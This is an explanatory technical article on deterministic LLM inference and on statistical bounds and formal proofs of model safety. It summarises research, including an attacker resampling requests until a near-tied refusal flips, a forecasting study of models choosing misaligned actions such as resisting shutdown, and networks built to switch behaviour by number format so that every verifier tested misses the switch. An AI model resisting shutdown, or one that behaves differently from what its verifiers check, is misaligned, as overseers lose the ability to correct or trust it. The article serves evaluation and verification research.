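A graphics processor runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels. Many kernels process each number separately, so the batch doesn't affect their results. Thinking Machines Lab focused on the three operations that add up many numbers for each token: normalisation (which rescales a token's internal values), matrix multiplication and attention. A batch-invariant kernel adds up a token's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch.

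Normalisation is the easiest operation to make batch-invariant. The kernel gives each token's numbers to one processor core, which adds them up. If there are more tokens than cores, each core handles several tokens in turn. If there are fewer, the batch-invariant version leaves the spare cores idle instead of splitting sums between them. This adds little time because small batches finish quickly anyway.

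Matrix multiplication is harder to make reproducible because the processor works on whole blocks of numbers, and its instructions for different block sizes may add them in different orders. The fastest block size depends on the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab used one configuration for every batch size, and its multiplication ran about 20 per cent slower than Nvidia's standard library.

Attention combines stored values from all the earlier tokens, so its sums grow with the text. When a model writes one token at a time, the kernel has to split each sum to keep the cores busy. Splitting every sum into the same number of pieces would not make the result repeatable. If the kernel always uses four pieces, then when the model writes token 1,000, it adds up 1,000 stored entries in pieces of 250. If the server later recomputes that token as part of a 2,000-token prompt, each piece has 500 entries,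 so the sum for token 1,000 is split only once, after entry 500. The same numbers are grouped differently and may round differently.

Fixing the size of the pieces solves this. With 256 entries per piece, the breaks come after entries 256, 512 and 768 in both cases. A longer text adds pieces at the end without moving the earlier breaks.

When the server processes a long prompt in chunks, it must also cut the prompt only at those breaks. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang, a widely used open-source inference engine, normally filled each chunk to its limit, so one user's prompt could determine where the software cut another's. SGLang's deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of the piece size.

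### The first measurements of speed

Thinking Machines Lab timed its kernels in vLLM, another open-source engine, by requesting 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each from an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor. The default software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42, which is about 62 per cent longer than the default. The company had made little effort to optimise the kernels.

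Later that month, SGLang's developers reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent with their two fastest attention kernels, but still recommended the mode mainly for debugging. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a similar loss of 24 to 36 per cent of SGLang's throughput when all requests were available from the start.

They also found that one request for deterministic output could slow down every other request in its batch. The server produced 931 tokens a second with 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed deterministic output, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels.

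### Computing at higher precision

Yuan and colleagues devised LayerCast to reduce the memory needed to run a model in FP32. It stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. They report that LayerCast uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and that the model produced different texts in different configurations for fewer than 3.4 per cent of problems.

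LayerCast makes the rounding errors smaller but doesn't fix the order of addition. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain why this can't eliminate flips. They measured the logit gap at 2.6 million positions and found it below 0.1 at about 1 per cent and below 0.001 at about one in 10,000. In this range, the share of positions at risk is roughly proportional to the size of the error, so making errors ten times smaller makes flips about ten times rarer, but only exact agreement eliminates them. Training a model to have larger gaps has the same limitation.

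Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of addition as well as computing in FP32. It also avoids the processor's specialised matrix units, whose internal rounding differs between generations of Nvidia hardware. This addresses a problem that batch invariance leaves open, which is getting the same text on different types of processor. They ran three models on four tests, using three types:

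- In ordinary BF16, between 31 and 100 per cent of problems gave different texts on at least two of the three types.
- With LayerCast, the figure was never above 0.51 per cent.
- With ReproFuse, one problem differed, in one of the 12 combinations of model and test, and its final answer was still the same.

Cooper and colleagues traced the remaining difference to attention, which ReproFuse doesn't replace. The H100's logit gaps were bitwise identical to those on the other two processors at only 9.6 per cent of positions, so its text still matches theirs only if the errors are too small to change the text. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

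### Checking a fast answer against a repeatable one

Gond and colleagues take a different approach that leaves the fast kernels in place. It borrows from speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model guesses several tokens and a large one checks them together. In LLM-42, the same model does both jobs:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in whatever batch is available and holds them back from the user.
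2. It runs the model over those tokens again in a block of fixed size. Most kernels use the same order of addition whenever the input has the same shape, so this second pass is repeatable.
3. If the tokens match, the server releases them. If not, it keeps those before the first mismatch, takes the next token from the second pass, and resumes from there.
4. It also replaces the stored values from the fast run with those from the check, because small differences in them could affect later tokens.

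The second pass is no more accurate than the first. It decides the result only because it gives the same answer every time.

Checking takes much less time per token than generating, since the model can process many known tokens at once. Large blocks use the processor most efficiently, but a mismatch then wastes more work. With blocks of 256 tokens, the server regenerated about 46 per cent as many tokens as it returned (or decoded in total, depending on how overhead is counted), compared with about 7 per cent for blocks of 32. LLM-42 therefore checks short blocks from several requests together.

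LLM-42 needs to check only the requests that ask for determinism. In the test with one such request among 11, it produced 911 tokens a second, against 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode. Even when every request asked for determinism, LLM-42 was faster in seven of eight offline tests. But in the prototype, each check briefly pauses all other requests, and the server can't reuse stored work from an earlier prompt that begins the same way.

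Flips happen mostly at near-ties, so checking every token seems wasteful. MarginGate, which Chu and colleagues built on their measurements of token flips, checks a token only when its logit gap is below a threshold. For each model, they chose the lowest tested threshold at which every text matched the reference. The table shows how much each method added to the running time of ordinary BF16, in batches of eight.

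| Model | Tokens MarginGate checked | MarginGate | LLM-42 | LayerCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.9% | +9.3% | +69.9% | +133.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.6% | +29.0% | +64.6% | +354.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | +23.9% | +47.5% | +373.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | +49.8% | +50.7% | +346.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5% | +84.5% | +72.0% | +345.1% |

MarginGate saves a lot of time on three of the models and almost none on Qwen2.5-7B. On the reasoning model, MarginGate checked half the tokens but took longer than LLM-42, which checked all of them. This may be partly because the prototype restarts generation after each correction, which a version built into the engine could avoid.

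The threshold is also set empirically, with no proof that it catches every flip. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest logit change that Chu and colleagues measured implies that a threshold of 1.81 should be enough, but at 2.0, 1.7 per cent of texts still differed from the reference. The method needed a threshold of 4.0 to match them all. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 120 texts per model. A test of that size would find no failures about 9 per cent of the time even if the true divergence rate were 2 per cent.

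### The deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Anyone running an open model can now turn on determinism with a single setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta but lists dozens of tested models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The feature supports AMD Instinct and Intel processors, as well as Nvidia's from the A100 generation onwards, while an earlier version of the page limited it to Nvidia's H and B series. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* covers Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei hardware. SGLang's deterministic mode handled only dense models in 2025, but the documentation's examples now include a mixture-of-experts model.

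How well these modes work depends on the model and on what changes between runs. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared full sets of logits bit by bit after changing the batch, dividing the prompt differently, supplying generated tokens as a prompt, or reusing stored results from an earlier request. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons with either of two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 (FA3) and Triton. SGLang's mode also passed them all with FA3, but with Triton it passed only 3 of 384 comparisons between generated and supplied tokens.

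Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, gave much worse results. The table shows the number of matching comparisons.

| Engine and attention kernel | Batch (of 296) | Prompt division (of 90) | Written or supplied (of 384) | Stored work (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM default, FA3 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
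| SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

A mismatch here means that at least one bit of one logit differed, which usually would not change the text. Still, an operator who turns on a deterministic mode without testing it on their model may not get determinism.

Qin and colleagues built Vosti, an engine with a machine-checked proof of determinism. They define an engine as deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state always give identical logits and tokens at every step both runs reach. The proof covers scheduling, stored values and the order of operations in the kernels, but it assumes the compiler is correct. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

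More recent measurements on larger systems show a greater slowdown than the early tests did. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, ran a 70-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model on four H100 processors. Deterministic mode multiplied the time per output token by 1.59 to 6.34 in SGLang and by 2.83 to 10.3 in vLLM, depending on the load. Much of this increase is probably due to queueing, since a slower server falls behind when requests keep arriving. Gond and colleagues also found that the slowdown in SGLang grew with load. Deterministic mode raised the median wait from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds at 12 requests a second, and from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds at 18.

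The slowdown can be much smaller. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the engine chooses between kernels according to the batch. Detent fixes the few values that affect this choice and tunes them in advance for the expected traffic. Its time per output token was 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual. But values tuned for the wrong kind of traffic can make it about four times slower, and changing them may change the outputs. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to fixed shapes so that the ordinary kernels always add in the same order, and reports 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than batch-invariant software.

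Xin and colleagues write a request's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

where x is the prompt, s the seed, M the model, D the deployment, T the values fixed in advance and B everything else happening on the server. Batch invariance means that a change in B never changes y. A change in D, which includes the engine's version and the type and number of processors, still can.

The number of processors matters because each computes part of a sum and the engine then combines the parts. Two parts give the same total in either order, but with four, the order in which they are grouped can change the rounding. In 2025, SGLang's deterministic mode therefore gave identical outputs only on one or two processors. vLLM now combines the parts in a fixed order, so repeated runs on four processors can give the same results, though these may differ from the results on two.

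Even in a supported mode, outputs can differ on some hardware. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, monishver11 describes a vLLM test that expects the same text with and without speculative decoding. With batch invariance turned on, the test failed intermittently on Nvidia's L4 processors but passed on other hardware.

### Repeatable sampling

These systems can also make sampled text repeatable. The standard sampling function in PyTorch, the library both engines are built on, is not repeatable when the batch changes. SGLang instead samples by shifting each token's score and picking the token with the highest result, using a hash function to compute the shifts from the seed.

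A fixed seed reliably reproduces sampled output only if the arithmetic is also repeatable. SGLang accepts a seed in both its normal and deterministic modes, but only the deterministic mode adds the batch-invariant kernels. That mode defaults to seed 42, so a user who wants varied answers has to supply different seeds.

This weakens Joshi and colleagues' case against deterministic systems, which is largely that such systems hide the variety in a model's answers. A tester can draw 10,000 answers with 10,000 different seeds and then reproduce any one of them. If a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001, finding it again with fresh random draws would take 10,000 more tries on average, while reusing its seed takes one.

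### Uses of exact repetition

Deterministic inference helps developers most directly when they test a change to their software. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. A developer who updated the engine and saw 33 answers change couldn't tell whether the update had changed them. With a deterministic engine, any difference must come from something the developer changed.

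Audits can also require identical outputs. Cooper and colleagues mention finance, healthcare and law, where a company may have to reproduce the exact response a system gave. The company must then keep the full prompt, the seed and the same software and hardware. The full prompt can include details such as the current date, which the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts. When Cooper and colleagues' tests ran over two days, the change of date alone produced different texts for up to 37.6 per cent of prompts.

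Matching numerical results are also useful in reinforcement learning, where an inference engine generates answers, a separate program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the model to make good answers more likely. The trainer recomputes the probability of each token, and if its arithmetic differs from the engine's, the model is in effect learning from the answers of a slightly different model. Xin and colleagues found that, with ordinary software, the engine and trainer computed exactly the same probability for only 1.0 to 47.7 per cent of tokens.

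In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, training without any correction for this mismatch collapsed partway through. It ran smoothly when the engine and trainer matched to the last bit, and also when a standard correction reweighted the answers, so exact agreement is one of several solutions. Detent achieves exact agreement with little slowdown. Generating the answers took 1.03 times as long as usual, and a complete training step took at most 1.18 times as long. Training with Detent stayed stable, while the ordinary run collapsed.

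Repeating a whole training run exactly also requires a deterministic trainer. LMSYS reports that two independent runs with an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical curves after the developers switched the trainer to deterministic settings.

### Identical wrong answers

None of these systems checks whether an answer is right. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine could satisfy their definition and still produce tokens that the model would not. For example, an engine that replied "yes" to every prompt would meet the definition. An engine that runs the model faithfully will still repeat the model's mistakes.

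In the Feynman test, "New York City" appeared in 8 of the 1,000 ordinary answers. If it had been false, an engineer investigating a complaint would have needed about 125 attempts on average to reproduce it. With a fixed order of addition, one attempt shows whether the current system makes the mistake, and another after a repair shows whether the mistake is gone.

But if the fixed order happens to produce the false answer, all 1,000 users get it instead of 8. If it happens to produce the true one, no one gets the false answer. Over many prompts, fixing the order should leave the number of mistakes about the same but concentrate them on particular prompts.

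If a service always returns the same output for the same prompt, an attacker can't get past a refusal by resending the request. Without that guarantee, a model using greedy decoding that is nearly tied between refusing and complying may refuse in one batch and comply in another. The attacker can still try other wordings, and one that works will keep working for everyone until the operator fixes it. The operator can replay that prompt to confirm the fix, but has to test other wordings separately.

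## Statistical bounds and formal proofs for deployed models

An operator who replays one prompt learns only about that prompt. Any guarantee about untested outputs or prompts requires either a statistical bound calculated from random samples or a formal proof. The guarantees each method can provide depend partly on whether the model samples its outputs.

| Scope of the guarantee | Model that samples | Greedy decoding with repeatable arithmetic |
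|---|---|---|
| One prompt | A limit on the failure rate | A definite yes or no, from one run and a reliable check |
| Prompts drawn at random from a known source | A limit on the overall failure rate | A limit on the share of prompts that fail |
| Every prompt in a set | A proof about every text the model could return | A proof about one text per prompt |

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a tester samples n independent answers to one prompt and finds no failures. If each answer fails with probability p, a clean test has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make that result very unlikely, so the tester rules out every p that gives it less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest remaining value satisfies

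(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean answers, the upper limit on the failure rate p is about 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This confidence level means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5 per cent of such tests would come out clean. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean an average of 1,000 failures per million requests. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean answers.

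*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which splits the 5 per cent between an upper and a lower limit. Its upper limit for the same test is 0.12 per cent. A tester who needs only an upper limit on the failure rate can use the one-sided figure. If one of the 3,000 answers had failed, the one-sided limit would rise to 0.16 per cent.

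The result applies only to one prompt, one decoding rule and one judge of failure, so a new wording or temperature has its own p. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, a limit of 0.1 per cent on flagged answers means a limit of 0.2 per cent on harmful ones. Testing many prompts also raises the limit for each. To be 95 per cent confident about 313 prompts at once, a simple correction divides the 5 per cent chance of error by 313, and 3,000 clean answers to each prompt then give a limit of 0.29 per cent.

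With greedy decoding and repeatable arithmetic, running one prompt 3,000 times produces the same text every time, so the runs after the first add no information. The tester can instead draw 3,000 prompts at random from real traffic and run each once. If none fails, the same formula gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the share of requests that fail. This test works equally well for a model that samples, because the random choice of prompts makes the draws independent. The bound does not cover an attacker's prompts, which are not chosen at random.

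### Adding up the harmful branches

Sampling can't show that p, the probability of a harmful answer, is above zero until it produces one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* instead computes a lower bound on p by adding up the probabilities of harmful answers. It arranges the possible answers to a prompt in a tree, where the root is the empty answer and each branch adds a token. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful answers would give p exactly, but the tree is far too large to search completely.

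A partial search is still useful because it gives a lower bound. In the earlier example, the first token was A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and one ending after B had probability 0.9. If that text contains a leaked password, a search that has looked only at B shows that the probability of a leak is at least 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Searching A can only add to this total, because probabilities are never negative and no answer belongs to two branches. The bound is therefore certain, provided that the judge has correctly classified the texts it has seen.

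The method treats an answer as harmful once its opening is harmful, so it can count a whole branch without following it to the end. It uses its limited computation on branches that seem fairly probable and likely to turn harmful. If it chooses branches poorly, the lower bound is smaller than it could be but still valid.

The experiments covered Phi-4 and two small Llama models. For four of the requests, all about dangerous or illegal acts, each search could generate only about 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers, so its lower limit was always zero. The tree search found a positive lower limit in 38 of the 40 combinations of request, temperature and top-k setting.

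Most of these limits were tiny. The highest was 1.34 × 10⁻⁶, and the highest for Phi-4 was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. At exactly the Phi-4 rate, a service with a billion requests a day would produce one such answer about every 90 years. The upper limit from sampling at the same setting was 28.4 per cent, so the two limits together leave a range from almost zero to more than a quarter. The upper limits were high mainly because a budget of 1,000 tokens yields few answers. One of them, 26.4 per cent, is what 12 clean answers would give, and a larger sample would lower it quickly.

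The judge was also crude. For three of the four requests, it only checked the answer against a list of three terms, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would have counted as harmful.

For Phi-4, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 reduced the limit from about 10⁻¹⁴ to below 10⁻³⁰, and the search found nothing at 0.2. Under greedy decoding, one path through the tree has probability one and all others have zero, so only that path needs to be checked.

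### Limits on both sides

Wadhwa and colleagues also get an upper limit from the tree, by keeping track of the probability they have not yet explored. Their method, BEAVER, always extends the most probable unfinished text. In the password example, it works as follows:

1. It computes the first-token distribution. Nothing is settled, so the chance of a leak is between 0 and 1.
2. It extends A, the more probable token, and finds that every ending is harmless. This settles 0.6 of the probability, and the chance of a leak is now at most 0.4.
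3. It extends B and finds the leaking text, so the chance is between 0.36 and 0.4. The remaining 0.04 belongs to endings it has not checked.

They prove that no other search of this kind can extend every partial text above a given probability in fewer runs of the model.

The experiments applied the method to five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. The table shows how many prompts had more than a 10 per cent chance of a bad answer, how many had at most a 10 per cent chance, and how many the method could not decide.

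| Model | Toxic text | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. It found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget, but that method adds up the probabilities of the distinct texts it has drawn, which is slow. A binomial interval would have been a stronger baseline. For Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER ran the model about 511 times per toxicity prompt, enough to sample 16 answers of 32 tokens. If 12 of the 16 were toxic, the one-sided 95 per cent lower limit would be above 50 per cent. BEAVER's advantage over such an interval is that its limits are certain.

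Those limits can support a statistical claim about many prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts at random from a larger collection, so they could apply a binomial interval to the number of risky ones. At 95 per cent confidence, at least 14 per cent of the prompts in the toxicity collection are risky for Qwen3-4B, and at least 83 per cent are risky for each of the three models with the most risky prompts. The prompts are deliberately hostile, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

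Answers in these tests were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, and longer answers are much harder to check. If the most probable token has probability 0.9 at every step, the most probable text of 32 tokens has probability 0.03, but one of 500 tokens has about 10⁻²³. Each text then has so little probability that the search would have to visit an impossibly large number of them. Greedy decoding avoids this problem because there is only one text to check, whatever its length.

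Reasoning models write far more than 32 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled the reasoning and applied BEAVER only to the final answer. In two models, the reasoning often contained a draft that passed the security check. In 22 per cent of those cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10 per cent chance of being insecure.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

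A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then receive a million after deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the small set to the large one. They estimate the probability that each test prompt produces an unwanted behaviour, then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

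They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that for the most dangerous prompts this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. This means the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. If the worst of 100 prompts typically has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2 per cent, for 10,000 prompts and about 1.7 per cent for 100,000.

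Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result in a full set of 10,000 to 90,000, mostly scoring each prompt by the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although 72 per cent were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been off by an average factor of at least 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

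When they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword, the average error was much smaller, about a factor of 1.5. They also predicted the chance that at least one of many prompts produces the harmful sentence when the model answers each prompt once. With 1,000 test prompts, those predictions were off by a factor of 20 on average.

The method can also forecast misaligned choices under greedy decoding. In another experiment, a model chose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as resisting shutdown. Greedy decoding picks the misaligned action whenever its probability exceeds one half. Jones and colleagues forecast how many system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) would push the probability above one half, using test sets in which none did. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of about 11, compared with more than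 10,000 for the bell-curve method.

These estimates are useful but not guaranteed, since the straight line may not continue. The ten highest scores depend on which prompts are in the test set, and the forecasts have no error bars. Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. That assumption may fail when the forecast matters most, because users find new applications and attackers adapt.

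### Proofs that cover every input in a set

Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves acceptably on every input in a set, including untested ones. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reviews the main methods for networks without randomness. A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it always reaches a verdict.

One common method pushes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a small example network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Suppose that both can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The network uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

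1. The first layer computes z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both lie between 0 and 2.
2. The second layer computes z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), which lies between 0 and 8, and z₄ = ReLU(2z₂ − z₁), which lies between 0 and 4.
3. The two output scores are y₁ = z₃, between 0 and 8, and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄, between −20 and 0.

The second score can therefore never exceed the first, for any of the infinitely many inputs. The ranges are wider than necessary, because z₁ and z₂ can't both be 2, and the true maximum of z₃ is 6. The proof still holds here, but in a deep network the excess can grow from layer to layer until the ranges overlap and the method can't prove anything. Complete methods avoid the excess by solving the problem exactly, which quickly becomes too slow as networks grow.

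### When the deployed arithmetic breaks the proof

Most such proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round. Jia and Rinard (2020) tried to exploit this difference in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained small image classifiers and chose 64 images that a complete verifier had certified as robust. They then dimmed each image until the certificate only just held, and searched within the certified range for a version that the real program would label differently. They repeated the search with five ways of computing one type of layer, and found such a version in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest of the five methods, which also rounds least accurately, accounted for 32 of these.

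The dimming put the images close to a tie, so the experiment doesn't show that such failures are common. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, ran a similar search on ordinary test images with three normally trained networks and a different verifier, and found no failures at the usual certified distances. He then added large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic. The verifier did not detect the change, and he found counterexamples to 7.9 per cent of the certificates for one network, although its ordinary accuracy had fallen by less than two points.

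Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the arithmetic they are running on. Computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. A hidden unit that computes this sum can therefore switch a network's behaviour according to the number format. One of their networks labelled 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in one format and 0.11 per cent in the other. Another network's behaviour depended on the order of addition, and on one set-up it labelled 0.11 per cent of images correctly when it processed them singly and 98.11 per cent in batches of ten. All eight verifiers they tested missed the switch based on number format.

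A deterministic system has a clear advantage for this kind of proof. Szász and colleagues note that the range method is sound for a deployed network if the method uses the same order of addition, precision and rounding as the real program. Batch-invariant software fixes that order. If the order can vary, the proof needs a margin large enough to cover every order that might occur.

### The margin that protects a greedy choice

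The earlier rule for greedy decoding, that the logit gap must be more than twice the largest shift, follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the leading token has logit a, a rival has logit b, and a change in the arithmetic moves each logit by at most d. In the worst case the leader falls to a − d and the rival rises to b + d. The gap between them is then still at least

(a − d) − (b + d) = (a − b) − 2d

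If the original gap between the top token and the runner-up exceeds 2d, the top token stays ahead of the runner-up. Every other token started no higher than the runner-up, so the top token stays ahead of those too, and greedy decoding makes the same choice.

A gap below 2d doesn't always cause a flip. According to *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a flip occurs exactly when another token's logit rises relative to the top token's by more than the original gap. If both logits rise by the same amount, the top token stays the same, however small the gap.

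The rule extends to a whole text, one token at a time. If the gap at the first token is above 2d, every run chooses the same token, so every run has the same context for the second. If the gap there also exceeds 2d, the second token is the same too, and so on. Where the gap is narrower, a proof can cover every token that might be chosen. If d were 0.05 and 1 per cent of gaps were below 0.1, a 500-token text would have about five such places. With two candidates at each, there would be 32 possible texts, which a program could check individually.

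Finding a d that always holds is difficult, since a typical shift is not enough. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* reports an average shift of about 0.026 per logit for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. That figure spreads a total change of 4.63 over 32,000 tokens, but a single logit could move by as much as 4.63 without exceeding the total. A measured maximum is safer, but a later prompt may produce a larger shift.

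Murray proves a limit instead of measuring one, and extends the rule to inputs that change. His theorem requires the computed gap to exceed the sum of three amounts: the most that the permitted change of input can move the gap, the largest rounding error in the gap on the original input, and the largest on any changed input. There are two rounding terms because the proof compares the computed gap with its exact value for both the original and the changed input. If every logit were within d of its exact value, the two rounding terms would total at most 4d.

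The same reasoning applies to tampering with training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* describes a system that divides the training data into parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on every token. Altering one example affects only one model, so it can move at most one vote from the leading token to another. A lead of 2k + 1 votes therefore survives k altered examples. As with rounding, the guarantee for a later token holds only if the earlier ones stay the same. The method certified stretches of eight tokens in models trained on human preferences, but it is slow because every model must run for each token.

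### How far proofs reach for language models

Murray's method takes milliseconds per input, and he certified networks on as many as 500,000 test cases. But his theorem covers simple feed-forward networks, not transformers, the design behind language models. The method also works poorly in low precision. Its worst-case error bound grows with the number of terms in a sum multiplied by the rounding error of each step, and it is useful only while that product is well below one. For a sum of 4,096 terms, a common size in language models, the product is 2 in FP16 and 16 in BF16. Actual errors are usually much smaller, because they partly cancel and many processors keep running totals in a more precise format, but the bound must hold even when errors don't cancel.

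Some parts of a proof for transformers exist. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) derives approximate limits on the rounding error in attention, showing, for example, that the softmax step passes on at most half of any small error in its input. These limits omit very small terms, so they can't supply a guaranteed d without further work. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops proofs about the inner workings of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. One test covered the first layer of BERT-tiny, which has only a few million parameters, on three sets of five paraphrased sentences.

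Mirman and colleagues certified image networks of nearly 100,000 neurons in 2020, and Murray notes that recent work on exact arithmetic has certified models with billions of parameters. That work bounds how much a model's score can change when its input moves a small distance. Rewording a prompt replaces whole tokens, which moves the input much further. There are also too many possible wordings to list, since ten choices for each of 20 words give 10²⁰ prompts. Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network, but its guarantees for text have covered only two or three changed words.

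Some formal guarantees are therefore possible even for large models. BEAVER handles 70 billion parameters because it runs the model without analysing its internals, but it covers only one prompt and a short answer at a time. The guarantee from a grammar mask holds for a model of any size because it doesn't depend on the network.

Randomness is the main obstacle to a guarantee only when the guarantee covers a long answer to a single known prompt. In that case, sampling can produce far too many texts to check, while greedy decoding produces just one. If the guarantee must cover every wording of a request, greedy decoding still leaves 10²⁰ texts, and the size of the network makes it hard to reason about them all together.

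Even a perfect verifier would need a definition of failure. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so they prove results about a program that stands in for one. Their toxicity test counts an answer as toxic if the classifier Detoxify gives any opening part of it a score of at least 0.5. A proof that a model never reaches that threshold would not rule out a cruel remark that Detoxify scores at 0.4.
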